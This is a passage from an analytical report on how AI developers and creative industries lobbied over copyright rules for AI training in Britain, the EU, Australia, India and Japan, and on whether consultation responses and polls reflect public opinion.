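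In July 2025 ministers held two roundtables. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a larger number of creative-industry bodies attended, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025). By November Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle and was promising to "reset" the discussion. Ministers then faced questions from the Lords committee that had helped to stop the 2022 plan. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a member pointed out that very few respondents to the consultation had supported any new exception.

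### What the government decided in March 2026

The Lords committee published its report on AI and copyright on 6 March 2026. Twelve days later, the government published the two documents required by the Act and said it would consider the committee's findings as its work continued. With so little time between the publications, the committee's hearings are more likely than its report to have affected the decision.

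| Option in the consultation | Main supporters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing law | A mix of creative, academic and technology organisations | It stays in force while the government gathers evidence |
| Require a licence in all cases | Most respondents, especially creators and their trade bodies | No change to copyright law for models trained abroad, and no disclosure duty |
| Broad exception | OpenAI, Anthropic and many startups | Not "at this time" |
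| Exception with opt-out | Google with changes, some techUK members, the publisher RELX | No longer preferred |

The government rejected the strictest option partly because it feared that some companies might delay releasing new models in Britain, or leave the market, if models trained abroad had to meet British licensing rules. This is an example of structural power, since no company had to threaten to leave.

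The government proposed working with industry to develop best practice on disclosure. Over 90% of respondents had agreed that developers should disclose their sources, but the proposal is closer to the general, industry-led approach that technology companies had asked for. The government also said it would look at a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research or public-interest uses such as finding harmful content online.

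Developers did not get the exception the government had preferred in December 2024, but they were no worse off than under existing law. The law on training stayed the same for both sides, and developers avoided a duty to disclose.

### Four explanations for the change

The government explained its decision in one sentence, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the fast-changing AI sector and international context. The next day Luther, a communications agency, gave a simpler explanation in *A coordinated comms campaign that caused the Government to re-think*. It called the "sheer force of input" to the consultation a decisive factor and praised the creative organisations for staying united. Luther sells advice on influencing Parliament to clients that include creative businesses, so it gains if they believe campaigns work. The article describes the campaign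 well but offers no evidence from inside government.

In both accounts, the responses mattered. They probably did, but their number cannot fully explain the decision, because most respondents wanted licensing in all cases and a duty to disclose, and the government adopted neither. The responses could have persuaded ministers to drop one option without persuading them to choose another. They also showed that the opt-out had few committed supporters. Creators rejected it, and several leading developers, whom it was meant to help, thought it too restrictive, which made it easier to abandon.

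Pressure from Parliament is the explanation that best fits the timing. Kyle withdrew his support for the opt-out while peers were repeatedly sending the bill back, and Freeman had withdrawn the earlier exception soon after a Lords committee attacked it. The same sequence under two parties makes coincidence less likely. But Kyle's change also came after the consultation closed, so the dates can't separate the effect of Parliament from the effect of the responses. The two were partly the same campaign, because the same organisations urged people to respond and supported Kidron. The government did not list parliamentary pressure among its reasons for dropping the opt-out, but ministers rarely say they changed a policy because they were having trouble passing a bill.

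Weak economic evidence was a good reason for caution, but it doesn't alone explain why the government changed its mind, because the evidence was hardly stronger when it chose its preferred option in December 2024. UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment, puts no monetary value on any option's costs or benefits and names no preferred option. Government officials knew of no frontier model training in British data centres. Large developers could keep training in America whatever Britain did, so the promised investment was uncertain, and the benefits might go mainly to smaller firms. The assessment still found that existing law significantly constrained the training of general-purpose models in Britain and that a broad exception would do most for the AI sector's growth.

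The assessment also shows why ministers might listen to creators without any campaign, even if they feared losing AI investment. It values the creative industries at £146 billion a year and the AI sector at about £12 billion. The £146 billion is misleading in this dispute because £62 billion of it comes from software and computer services, including many AI firms. But the remaining £84 billion is still seven times the AI sector's output.

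Foreign litigation explains why the government delayed legislating better than it explains why the government dropped its preference. If American courts narrow fair use, Britain could attract developers with a modest exception, but if they don't, even a generous one may attract few. EU courts were still working out the scope of the exception that Britain had planned to imitate. These were reasons to wait, but the government could have waited without dropping its preference. Kyle also dropped it before the first big American rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, and before the English ruling on Stable Diffusion that November.

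Opposition from creators and in Parliament therefore probably ended the government's preference for the opt-out, and uncertainty about the economic effects and how foreign courts would rule then kept ministers from choosing a replacement. An internal note from spring 2025 giving Kyle's reasons could confirm or overturn this. Developers' access did not get them an exception in either attempt. It may have helped get the opt-out proposed or keep the disclosure duty out of the Act, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

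### The rest of 2026

The government had not changed the law on training by the end of November. In July Kanishka Narayan became Britain's first AI minister to attend Cabinet, and the reorganisation that followed left it unclear who was responsible for copyright. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October to ask who was responsible and when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their work online (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

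The government also pointed to that review when campaigners called for disclosure. A petition for a legal duty to disclose training data passed 10,000 signatures, and the government replied in August that the review would look at best practice, according to Phelan in *Protect creators' rights*.

AI companies continued to recruit people with experience of government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The appointment came after the March decision and so can't have caused it, but it gives Anthropic someone who knows the government well if ministers return to copyright.

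In November Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to find that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in Britain, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 30 November the performers' union, Equity, published a letter asking for a legal right to object to digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice. Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed the letter. Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet signed it, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The government had planned to open a consultation on digital replicas that summer, but in October Dinenage was still asking when it would begin.

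## What do the European Union, Australia, India and Japan show?

While developers were asking Britain for a copyright exception, they and their trade associations were also lobbying other governments. Japan already had a broad exception, the EU had one with an opt-out for rightsholders, and Australia and India had none that clearly covered AI training.

### The EU's exception and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and Article 4 covers everyone else, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Legislators added Article 4 quite late. Eleonora Rosati told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the UK, then still a member, played a key role in this because it thought an exception for a few beneficiaries would not be enough. ChatGPT was released more than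 three years after the directive was adopted, so the lobbying for Article 4 was not about chatbots.

Lawyers have argued ever since about whether Article 4 covers training generative models. The EU's Court of Justice now has its first generative AI case, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general advising the court, concluded that Article 4 generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also thought the question hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) warns that some of his views on hypothetical points are provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

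Szpunar was less helpful to developers on chatbots' answers. He thinks an answer may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot fetches a news article and reuses its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

The AI Act of 2024 created no new copyright exception. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data (Pinsent Masons, *European Council prepares for debate on copyright under AI Act*). Under the Act's introductory text, the copyright policy should meet EU standards wherever the training took place. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, treats this as binding on anyone who sells a model in the EU. Rosati was more cautious, saying the effect abroad depends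 on how authorities interpret the Act.

The summaries give rights holders information that neither Washington nor London has given them, but in little detail. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a lower threshold for small firms. An illustrator might learn that a company scraped a site that hosts her portfolio, but not whether it copied her drawings. The European Writers' Council had wanted a list of every title.

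### How the code of practice changed

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. In September 2024 the European Commission asked independent experts to draft it, according to Euronews (2025). Members of the European Parliament had already warned against relying too heavily on model developers for input.

The most detailed account of the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence in Brussels. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), they interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, and obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. They found that the drafters held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half the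 invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Both accounts could be accurate, since developers could be a small group and still have better access.

Copyright was especially contentious. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper. Google and Microsoft objected to provisions in the early drafts that would have had them check the copyright status of datasets they got from others and ensure lawful access to protected works. They argued that these provisions reversed the burden of proof.

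Rights holders said some of the same provisions were too weak. In one of their *Joint letters*, they pointed out that EU law requires lawful access, whereas the second draft might require only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. The next draft was even further from what they wanted.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from others | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No separate measure |
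| Lawful access | Make reasonable and proportionate efforts | General requirement removed, according to picture agencies | Wider ban on bypassing technical barriers, such as paywalls |
| Infringing uses and outputs | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing outputs | Use proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs and prohibit infringing uses |

The picture agencies' association said the changes could give the impression that AI developers may use anything without a paywall (CEPIC's *From Bad to Worse*). The Swedish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, objected that companies would have to avoid only the pirate sites that courts or authorities had recognised as such, according to Piracy Monitor's *Rights-holders call EU's AI Code of Practice inadequate*. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes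 more mildly, saying it keeps the core of the earlier drafts in simpler and clearer form.

This is better evidence of influence than the public record contains for the United States or Britain. The companies made specific requests, and the next draft moved towards their position on those points. The investigation also found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that checking for the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination become optional, and the third draft made it optional. That request didn't concern copyright, but the shared wording suggests that the two competitors had coordinated their lobbying on the code.

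However, the campaigners produced no note in which a drafter gave the companies' arguments as the reason for a change, and other reasons are plausible. The Commission had made cutting regulation a priority, and its technology commissioner had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European treatment of American technology firms. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also sent a letter against the code. News of the letter, however, came only after the third draft. Companies may have encouraged some of this pressure, but the investigation does not establish how much.

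The developers' legal argument also had support outside the industry. In *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU’s artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), the think tank Bruegel still found the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright.

Developers also had leverage because the code was voluntary and would achieve little if they refused to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened that the company would not sign unless the code changed significantly. One civil society participant told the investigators that officials didn't want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Meta refused anyway, while OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed.

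The final code favoured rights holders by widening the ban on bypassing technical barriers, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, but it also helped developers by dropping the separate measure on other people's datasets. Bruegel, which had criticised the third draft, judged in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that the changes would keep AI growing for now.

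The trade association CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also objected to the final code, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Lobbies have good reason to complain about almost any text if they expect officials to revise it later, and the Commission has said it will update the code, so objections from both sides don't show that it is balanced.

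### Brussels reconsiders the exception

In March 2026 the European Parliament sided largely with rights holders. Its non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), says current law is insufficient and calls for an itemised list of the protected works used in training. If a developer wasn't fully transparent, courts would presume that it had used the works at issue unless it proved otherwise. Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and rejects a global licence in return for a flat fee. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

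Parliament cannot turn the resolution into law by itself, because the European Commission has to propose legislation first. The Commission welcomed the resolution but committed mainly to exploring and assessing. It is reviewing the 2019 directive and studying a central registry of opt-outs, which would use digital fingerprints to recognise works even when copies appear on sites the copyright owners don't control. A targeted consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). CCIA's *In Pictures* (2026) says the Commission's initiative on AI and copyright is expected in early 2027.

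Technology companies have responded by defending the exception they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked Britain for an exception with no opt-out, but in Brussels the likely alternative to Article 4 is a stricter rule. CCIA's *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026) urges the Commission to support international standards for opt-outs and not to mandate flawed mechanisms. An industry-commissioned study estimated that reopening the rules could put up to €600 billion a year at risk, according to *Tech group warns EU copyright overhaul could put €600bn in AI value* (Preiss, 2026).

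Think tanks have made similar arguments. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) calls the opt-out balanced but says that a fully unrestricted exception could bring larger economic gains. A footnote on the first page discloses that Meta paid for the research. This counts as disclosed sponsorship under the test applied to front groups, but a reader who sees only a quotation from the brief would not know about Meta's funding.

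Oscar Guinea of the think tank ECIPE also argues for keeping Article 4, in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*. Guinea writes that the creative industries produced €202 billion in 2023, while five other sectors, including finance and cars, together produced more than nine times as much. If those sectors shrank by 1%, the creative industries would have to grow by more than 9% to make up for it. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that licensing would shrink those sectors by 1%, or at all. Each side also uses a figure for the creative sector's size that suits its case. Parliament's resolution puts the sector at 6.9% of the EU's GDP, whereas €202 billion is little more than 1%.

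Not everyone who responded to the Commission fits into one of the two camps. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons asks for a broader research exception and a standard for opt-outs, which might please developers, but it also asks for a levy to support freely available information.

Developers have more money to spend on this lobbying than most of their opponents. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights*. Meta spends the most, at €10 million a year (Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). Like the Washington figures, these totals cover lobbying on all subjects, not just copyright.

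It is also unclear whether the EU's rule has helped rights holders to sell licences. *AI-related rights licensing agreements still 'rare,' EU countries say* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that European governments and the organisations that collect royalties said licences were still rare and blamed developers' reluctance to negotiate. The collecting organisations have an interest in blaming developers. Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, told the House of Lords committee that the deals companies do sign are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those deals resulted from the opt-out, ordinary demand for good data or fear of lawsuits elsewhere.

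### Australia: the government refuses

Australian law permits "fair dealing" for certain purposes, such as research and news reporting, but has neither an American-style fair use rule nor an exception for text and data mining. In 2023 Google asked the government for a copyright system that would allow AI training, with workable opt-outs. In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, said in a televised speech that an exception could bring billions of dollars of foreign investment.

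A week later the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a TDM exception limited to fair uses in an interim report and asked for views. Musicians, authors, news publishers and collecting societies objected, and the trade union federation also wanted creators to be paid. On 26 October 2025 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception. She asked an advisory group to examine licensing instead, including a possible paid collective scheme. In its final report that December, the Commission recommended watching the market for three years before considering changes to the law.

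Creators could fairly call this a victory, but it is weaker evidence of influence than the British government's retreat from its own preferred option. The Australian government never adopted the Productivity Commission's idea, and by August 2025 the arts minister, Tony Burke, was already saying the government did not intend to weaken copyright. Earlier Australian governments had declined to introduce fair use after official bodies recommended it in 2014 and 2016. The campaign may have made refusal easier or faster, but ministers might have refused without it.

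### India: access for everyone, at a price

India also has fair dealing and no text and data mining exception. In 2024 the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi over training. The following year the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee to examine the law. Technology companies asked the committee for an exception, while American and Indian film producers lobbied against one.

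The committee's working paper of December 2025 proposed something neither side had asked for, a mandatory paid licence covering any work that developers could lawfully access. Developers would owe royalties once they made money from their models, and a government-appointed body would set the rates, probably as a share of revenue. The committee rejected an opt-out partly because small creators would struggle to use one.

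Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, had a seat on the committee and filed a formal dissent. It wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial text and data mining, with a way for copyright owners to opt out, and warned that compulsory payments would slow innovation.

India's proposal also shows a weakness of scoring policies on a single scale from permissive to strict. Developers would have more certain access to Indian works than they have in the EU, where owners can opt out, but they would have to pay for it. Rights holders would gain an income but lose their veto. The proposal would therefore look like a win for developers if scored only on permission, and a loss if scored only on payment. Nasscom's dissent suggests that the cost mattered more than the access to the companies it represents. It also shows that a seat on the committee was not enough to decide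 the outcome. The working paper was a proposal for consultation and did not itself change the law.

### Japan: the permissive rule came first

Japan's parliament passed its current exception, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in 2018. It is broader than an earlier exception for computer analysis, which dated from 2009. It does not cover uses meant for enjoying a work's content or uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Commercial users qualify, and owners have no general right to opt out.

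Japanese businesses had asked for more flexible exceptions before the 2018 law, so lobbying may have contributed to it, but that lobbying can't have come from the companies now selling generative AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Japan's prime minister in April 2023, five years after the law passed. Someone who knew about the meeting and the permissive rule, but not when the law passed, could easily have connected them.

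Since then, most calls for change have come from rights holders, including newspaper publishers, illustrators and other creators who want stronger protection. In 2024 a subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, issued guidance after a consultation that drew nearly 25,000 comments. The guidance left the statute unchanged but described uses the exception might not cover, such as training a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, or copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. A developer that gathers data from a site it knows hosts pirated material also risks greater responsibility if its model later infringes. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and it treats an artist's general style as unprotected, so it gave creators less than many wanted.

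### Why the comparison cannot isolate lobbying

| Place | Starting rule | What developers or their associations wanted | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Exception with opt-out, 2019 | Keep the exception and soften the code | Authors, publishers, music and picture businesses | Exception kept, duties added, code partly softened; review continues in late 2026 |
| Australia | No TDM exception | A new exception | Creators, news publishers, unions | Government refused in October 2025 |
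| India | No TDM exception | A new exception with opt-out | Film producers and other rights holders | Committee proposed a mandatory paid licence in December 2025 |
| Japan | Broad exception, 2018 | Favourable rule already in place | Newspapers, illustrators and other creators | Exception kept, with limits explained in 2024 |

Each jurisdiction's existing law predicts the outcome better than anything known about the lobbying. Australia refused to add an exception for training, while Japan and the EU have so far kept theirs. Britain and the United States haven't changed their statutes on training either. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that defenders of existing policy have the advantage. Only India has proposed a clear break from its existing law, and it may not adopt the proposal.

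Besides their starting rules, Japan and Australia differ in their legal traditions, the size of their technology and creative industries, the governing party's ties to unions, and when the argument took place. To isolate the effect of lobbying, a researcher would need countries that were similar in all these respects but had different amounts of lobbying. With four cases and more than four plausible causes, several explanations can fit every result, and adding Britain and the United States doesn't help much.

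The cases also influence one another. Britain modelled its opt-out proposal on the EU's exception, and Guinea cites the US government's support for fair use as a reason to keep Article 4. The amount of lobbying is hard to compare because each country records different things. Companies may also lobby hardest where they expect to lose, which could make lobbying appear to backfire in a simple comparison.

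These cases can still rule out some sweeping claims. Japan shows that a country can adopt a permissive rule without any pressure from generative AI companies. In Australia, the industry asked for an exception and had some support from the government's economic advisers, but did not get one.

The drafts of the EU code offer a better test, because the same people rewrote many clauses at the same time and under the same political pressures. A researcher could check whether the clauses that Google and Microsoft attacked became weaker than those they ignored. If they did, the Commission's general enthusiasm for deregulation would be a less convincing explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory describes obligations turning into encouragements throughout the third draft, which a general change of political mood would also produce.

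## Do consultation responses reflect what the public thinks?

Four government consultations in Britain, the United States and Japan, each partly or wholly about AI and copyright, together drew more than 55,000 responses. Most of the individuals whose responses have been analysed objected to unlicensed training or to generative AI in general, and rights holders have cited the results as evidence of wide support for their position. Surveys of the wider public mostly lean the same way, but less strongly, and many respondents have no opinion.

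### Who answered in Britain

The UK consultation asked people to choose among four options. The UK Government reported the answers of the 10,112 people and organisations that used its online survey. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Option | Share of online responses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 8,900 |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 710 |
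| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 300 |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | 50 |
| No preference given | 1.5% | 150 |

About 1,400 more responses came by email. Not all named an option, though officials said they generally expressed the same views. A lower figure for licensing, 81%, probably includes the emails.

Some news outlets took these figures for public opinion. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said in its headline that "just 3 percent of the public" agreed with the government, and MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* described the results as advice from the public. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences to copy published works, was more careful in saying that the consultation showed "overwhelming support" for licensing, which is true of the people who responded.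 Only about 300 online respondents chose the government's option, and the other 50 million or so adults in the country were not surveyed.

The respondents were not representative of those adults. The UK government said most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, including many from individual creators and performers. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licences to be required in all cases, while most from the technology sector wanted one of the two exceptions. The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on how many people each sector got to respond, and the government acknowledged that the result partly reflected the large turnout among creators.

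A count of responses also doesn't show how many people they represent. The British Copyright Council says in its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* that it represents more than 500,000 creators and performers, yet its submission counts as one response, the same as an illustrator's. Adding up memberships wouldn't solve the problem, because some of the 500,000 probably sent their own responses, some belong to several associations, and others may disagree with what the council wrote for them.

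After the consultation closed, the government promised that a human would read every response without AI or other automated tools. About 80 intellectual property officials and analysts read an average of roughly 140 responses each. They recorded the themes in each answer, whether it was positive or negative, and any specific proposals. This let them see which views went together. People who wanted licensing, for example, often wanted disclosure of training data too. Several respondents proposed narrower exceptions for activities such as research, which wasn't one of the consultation's four options. The government said it checked that readers interpreted responses consistently, but it didn't publish how often two readers disagreed about the same response.

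### What happens if the templates are removed

Developers' supporters can object that many of the responses used templates. The government counted "over 3000" template responses, which it also described as "just under a third" of the total. Those descriptions don't quite match, since 3,000 is 26% of the 11,520 responses and a third is 3,840, so both numbers are worth trying.

The calculation below assumes the worst case for licensing, in which every template response came through the online survey and backed requiring a licence in all cases.

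- With every online response included: 8,900 ÷ 10,112 = 88%
- Without 3,000 templates: (8,900 − 3,000) ÷ (10,112 − 3,000) = 5,900 ÷ 7,112 = 83%
- Without a third of all responses: (8,900 − 3,840) ÷ (10,112 − 3,840) = 5,060 ÷ 6,272 = 81%

Templates made little difference to the result. Excluding them would bring support for licensing down to 50% only if about 7,700 of the online responses were templates, twice the higher estimate. Officials may have missed some templates that people had reworded, but probably not thousands.

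The calculation doesn't account for self-selection, the distortion that arises when people decide for themselves whether to respond. Suppose the British public were evenly divided, but people who favoured licensing were seven times as likely to respond as people who didn't. Seven of every eight responses, or 88%, would then favour licensing. Every response could be sincere and the respondent's own work, and the total would still badly misrepresent public opinion. A sevenfold difference is plausible, since creators had their incomes at stake and most other people had probably never heard of the consultation.

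A larger consultation would have the same problem. In a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For 88% of 10,112 people, the margin is 0.6 percentage points. But the formula covers only the chance error in random sampling, and these respondents were not randomly sampled. If ten times as many people had responded and the sevenfold difference had remained, the margin would have shrunk to 0.2 points, but the result would have been just as wrong.

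### What analysts made of the American and Japanese comments

The U.S. Copyright Office received 10,371 comments in its inquiry. IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments* describes how analysts sorted them with a language model. They gave the model a question, such as whether a comment was positive, neutral or negative about AI, and examples that a person had already labelled. People then reviewed the model's answers, though the article gives no error rate.

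The analysts divided the comments into 9,788 "General Public Comments", of which 91.1% were negative, and 583 "Expert Comments", of which 51.8% were negative, 35% neutral and 13.2% positive. They called the expert comments more meaningful, but they classified a comment as expert if it came with a detailed document attached. A photographer with 30 years' experience who typed three sentences into the form would count as the general public, and a company whose lawyers sent a PDF would count as an expert. Length is a reasonable guide to how much an official can learn from a comment, but it also reflects who has the resources to write a long one.

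Opinions in the detailed comments varied with who sent them, as in Britain. Three-quarters of content creators were negative, compared with 21.4% of technology companies, while 70.6% of researchers were neutral. A different mix of senders would have changed the 51.8% figure even if nobody's opinion had changed.

The article's figures don't support its conclusion about fair use. Of the 242 detailed comments on whether fair use should cover training, 39% (about 94) argued that it should not. The analysts took this to mean that there was "broad-spread support" for applying fair use. But the other 61% include both neutral and supportive comments, and the article doesn't give separate figures for them. On another question in the same analysis, whether AI-assisted work should qualify for copyright, 36.6% were against, about 21% were in favour and the rest were neutral. If the comments on fair use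 divided similarly, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one.

Sentiment about AI is also a poor measure of people's views on training data. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes a survey of about 250 artists, 61% of whom saw AI models as a threat to art workers. Yet 46% called AI art models a positive development in art, so at least a few must have held both views. If a language model had to label those artists' comments either positive or negative, the label would leave out part of what they meant.

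Some researchers leave out short comments. To study what evidence people cited, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped 10,452 as too short to be likely to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80% of these. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns. In the remaining 2,664, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters once the researchers allowed for length. This sample suits a study of citations, but it isn't a reliable guide to what the public told the government because it excludes thousands of comments from individuals.

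Individuals and organisations emphasised different issues in the White House consultation on the AI Action Plan, so an analyst's findings depend heavily on whose responses they read. Of the 10,068 responses that NITRD published, 755 came from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Nearly all the individuals raised the risk of copyright infringement, although the White House had asked about AI policy in general. Organisations also commonly discussed copyright, along with other subjects such as AI education, energy supply and privacy.

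When thousands of people answer a broad question with the same narrow concern, somebody has probably encouraged them to write. The Copyright Alliance's letter-writing drive may account for some of these comments. The near-unanimity is therefore better evidence of who heard about the consultation than of what Americans want from AI policy.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs received nearly 25,000 comments on its copyright guidance. *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (Matsuoka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) studied the 2,998 comments from individuals that the agency had published. A version of GPT-4 scored each writer's stance on generative AI from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the researchers split the comments at 0.5. They counted 2,721 comments (91%) as negative and 277 as positive. The method had no neutral category, but the typical score was 0.01, so few of the negative comments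 can have been close to 0.5. The researchers acknowledged that people may dispute whether the comments represent Japanese society. They mainly wanted to study how supporters and critics argued, which doesn't require a representative sample.

### Why a survey can do better

In a survey, the pollster chooses whom to ask. The best method is a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Epoch AI (2026) used one to question 2,021 American adults about AI, and explains that this reduces self-selection bias. It can't eliminate the bias, because people can still refuse to take part. Epoch AI also weighted the answers to match the census, so that underrepresented groups counted for more. Unequal weights make a result less certain, so Epoch AI calculated its margins of error as if it had questioned fewer people.

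YouGov, which has carried out several of the surveys on training data, uses a panel of people who have volunteered to answer questions online, and weights the results by characteristics such as age, education and region. Like people who respond to consultations, panel members select themselves, but they sign up to take surveys on many subjects. Their decision to join has much less to do with copyright than an illustrator's decision to answer a copyright consultation.

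Academic surveys can be unrepresentative too. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Ninety percent were against and 4% in favour, much like the consultations. But they recruited participants through university email lists, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website whose users fill in each other's questionnaires, and asked them to pass the survey on. Most participants were European, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996.

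Loakman and Lin also questioned 76 volunteers who work on AI in universities or industry. They sided with the public against training without consent, by 64% to 31%. Because the researchers recruited both groups in similar ways, the difference between them is more believable than either group's percentages.

### What the surveys found

The most favourable result for developers comes from *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA commissioned Freshwater Strategy to ask British voters about letting AI models learn from publicly available online content, such as websites, news articles and images. Supporters led opponents by 14 percentage points. The announcement omits the sample size and the share of voters with no opinion, so the lead could be 52% to 38% or 34% to 20%.

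Among people who use AI assistants, the lead was 37 points. CCIA argued that the political case for reform would therefore become stronger as more people used AI. It didn't mention what this implies about everyone else. CCIA says that 68% of voters use AI assistants, so the lead among the other 32%, called x here, has to satisfy:

0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × x = 14

That gives x = −35, so opponents led by about 35 points among non-users. It is unclear whether non-users will change their minds once they try a chatbot. Using AI may make people more favourable to training, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it.

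The pollster was not neutral. Two months earlier, its UK manager, Matthew Lesh, had published a policy brief with the think tank Onward arguing that outdated copyright law threatened Britain's AI ambitions (Freshwater Strategy, *UK AI at Risk*, 2025). This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to examine the poll's questions closely.

The publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned YouGov to ask 2,221 British adults whether AI companies should have to pay for what they have used from content creators. According to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, 67% said yes, 9% said no and 24% took neither side. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two points on the 67%, which is too small to explain the lead.

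In the United States, the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents creative-industry groups, commissioned a poll of Donald Trump voters. Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025) reports that 87% agreed that developers should get permission before using creative works to train "for-profit" models, and that "effective guardrails" should protect people from exploitation. Polling Trump voters made sense for a campaign that wanted to influence a Trump administration, but the poll did not measure the views of other voters.

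The campaign commissioned another American poll in 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that protecting copyright and putting guardrails on AI had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. This result is relevant to developers' frequent argument that strict copyright rules would help China, but it doesn't show which goal matters more to people, since they can support both. To find out, a pollster would have to ask what they would choose if they couldn't have both.

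YouGov has also asked about training in surveys for which it names no outside sponsor. In May 2024, it asked 12,841 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on the open internet (*Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed*, 2024). Of those surveyed, 44% thought they should not, 20% thought they should, and 36% chose neither answer. Opponents outnumbered supporters in both parties, by 48% to 21% among Republicans and 43% to 24% among Democrats. These figures are old for AI, and many more Americans have used chatbots since.

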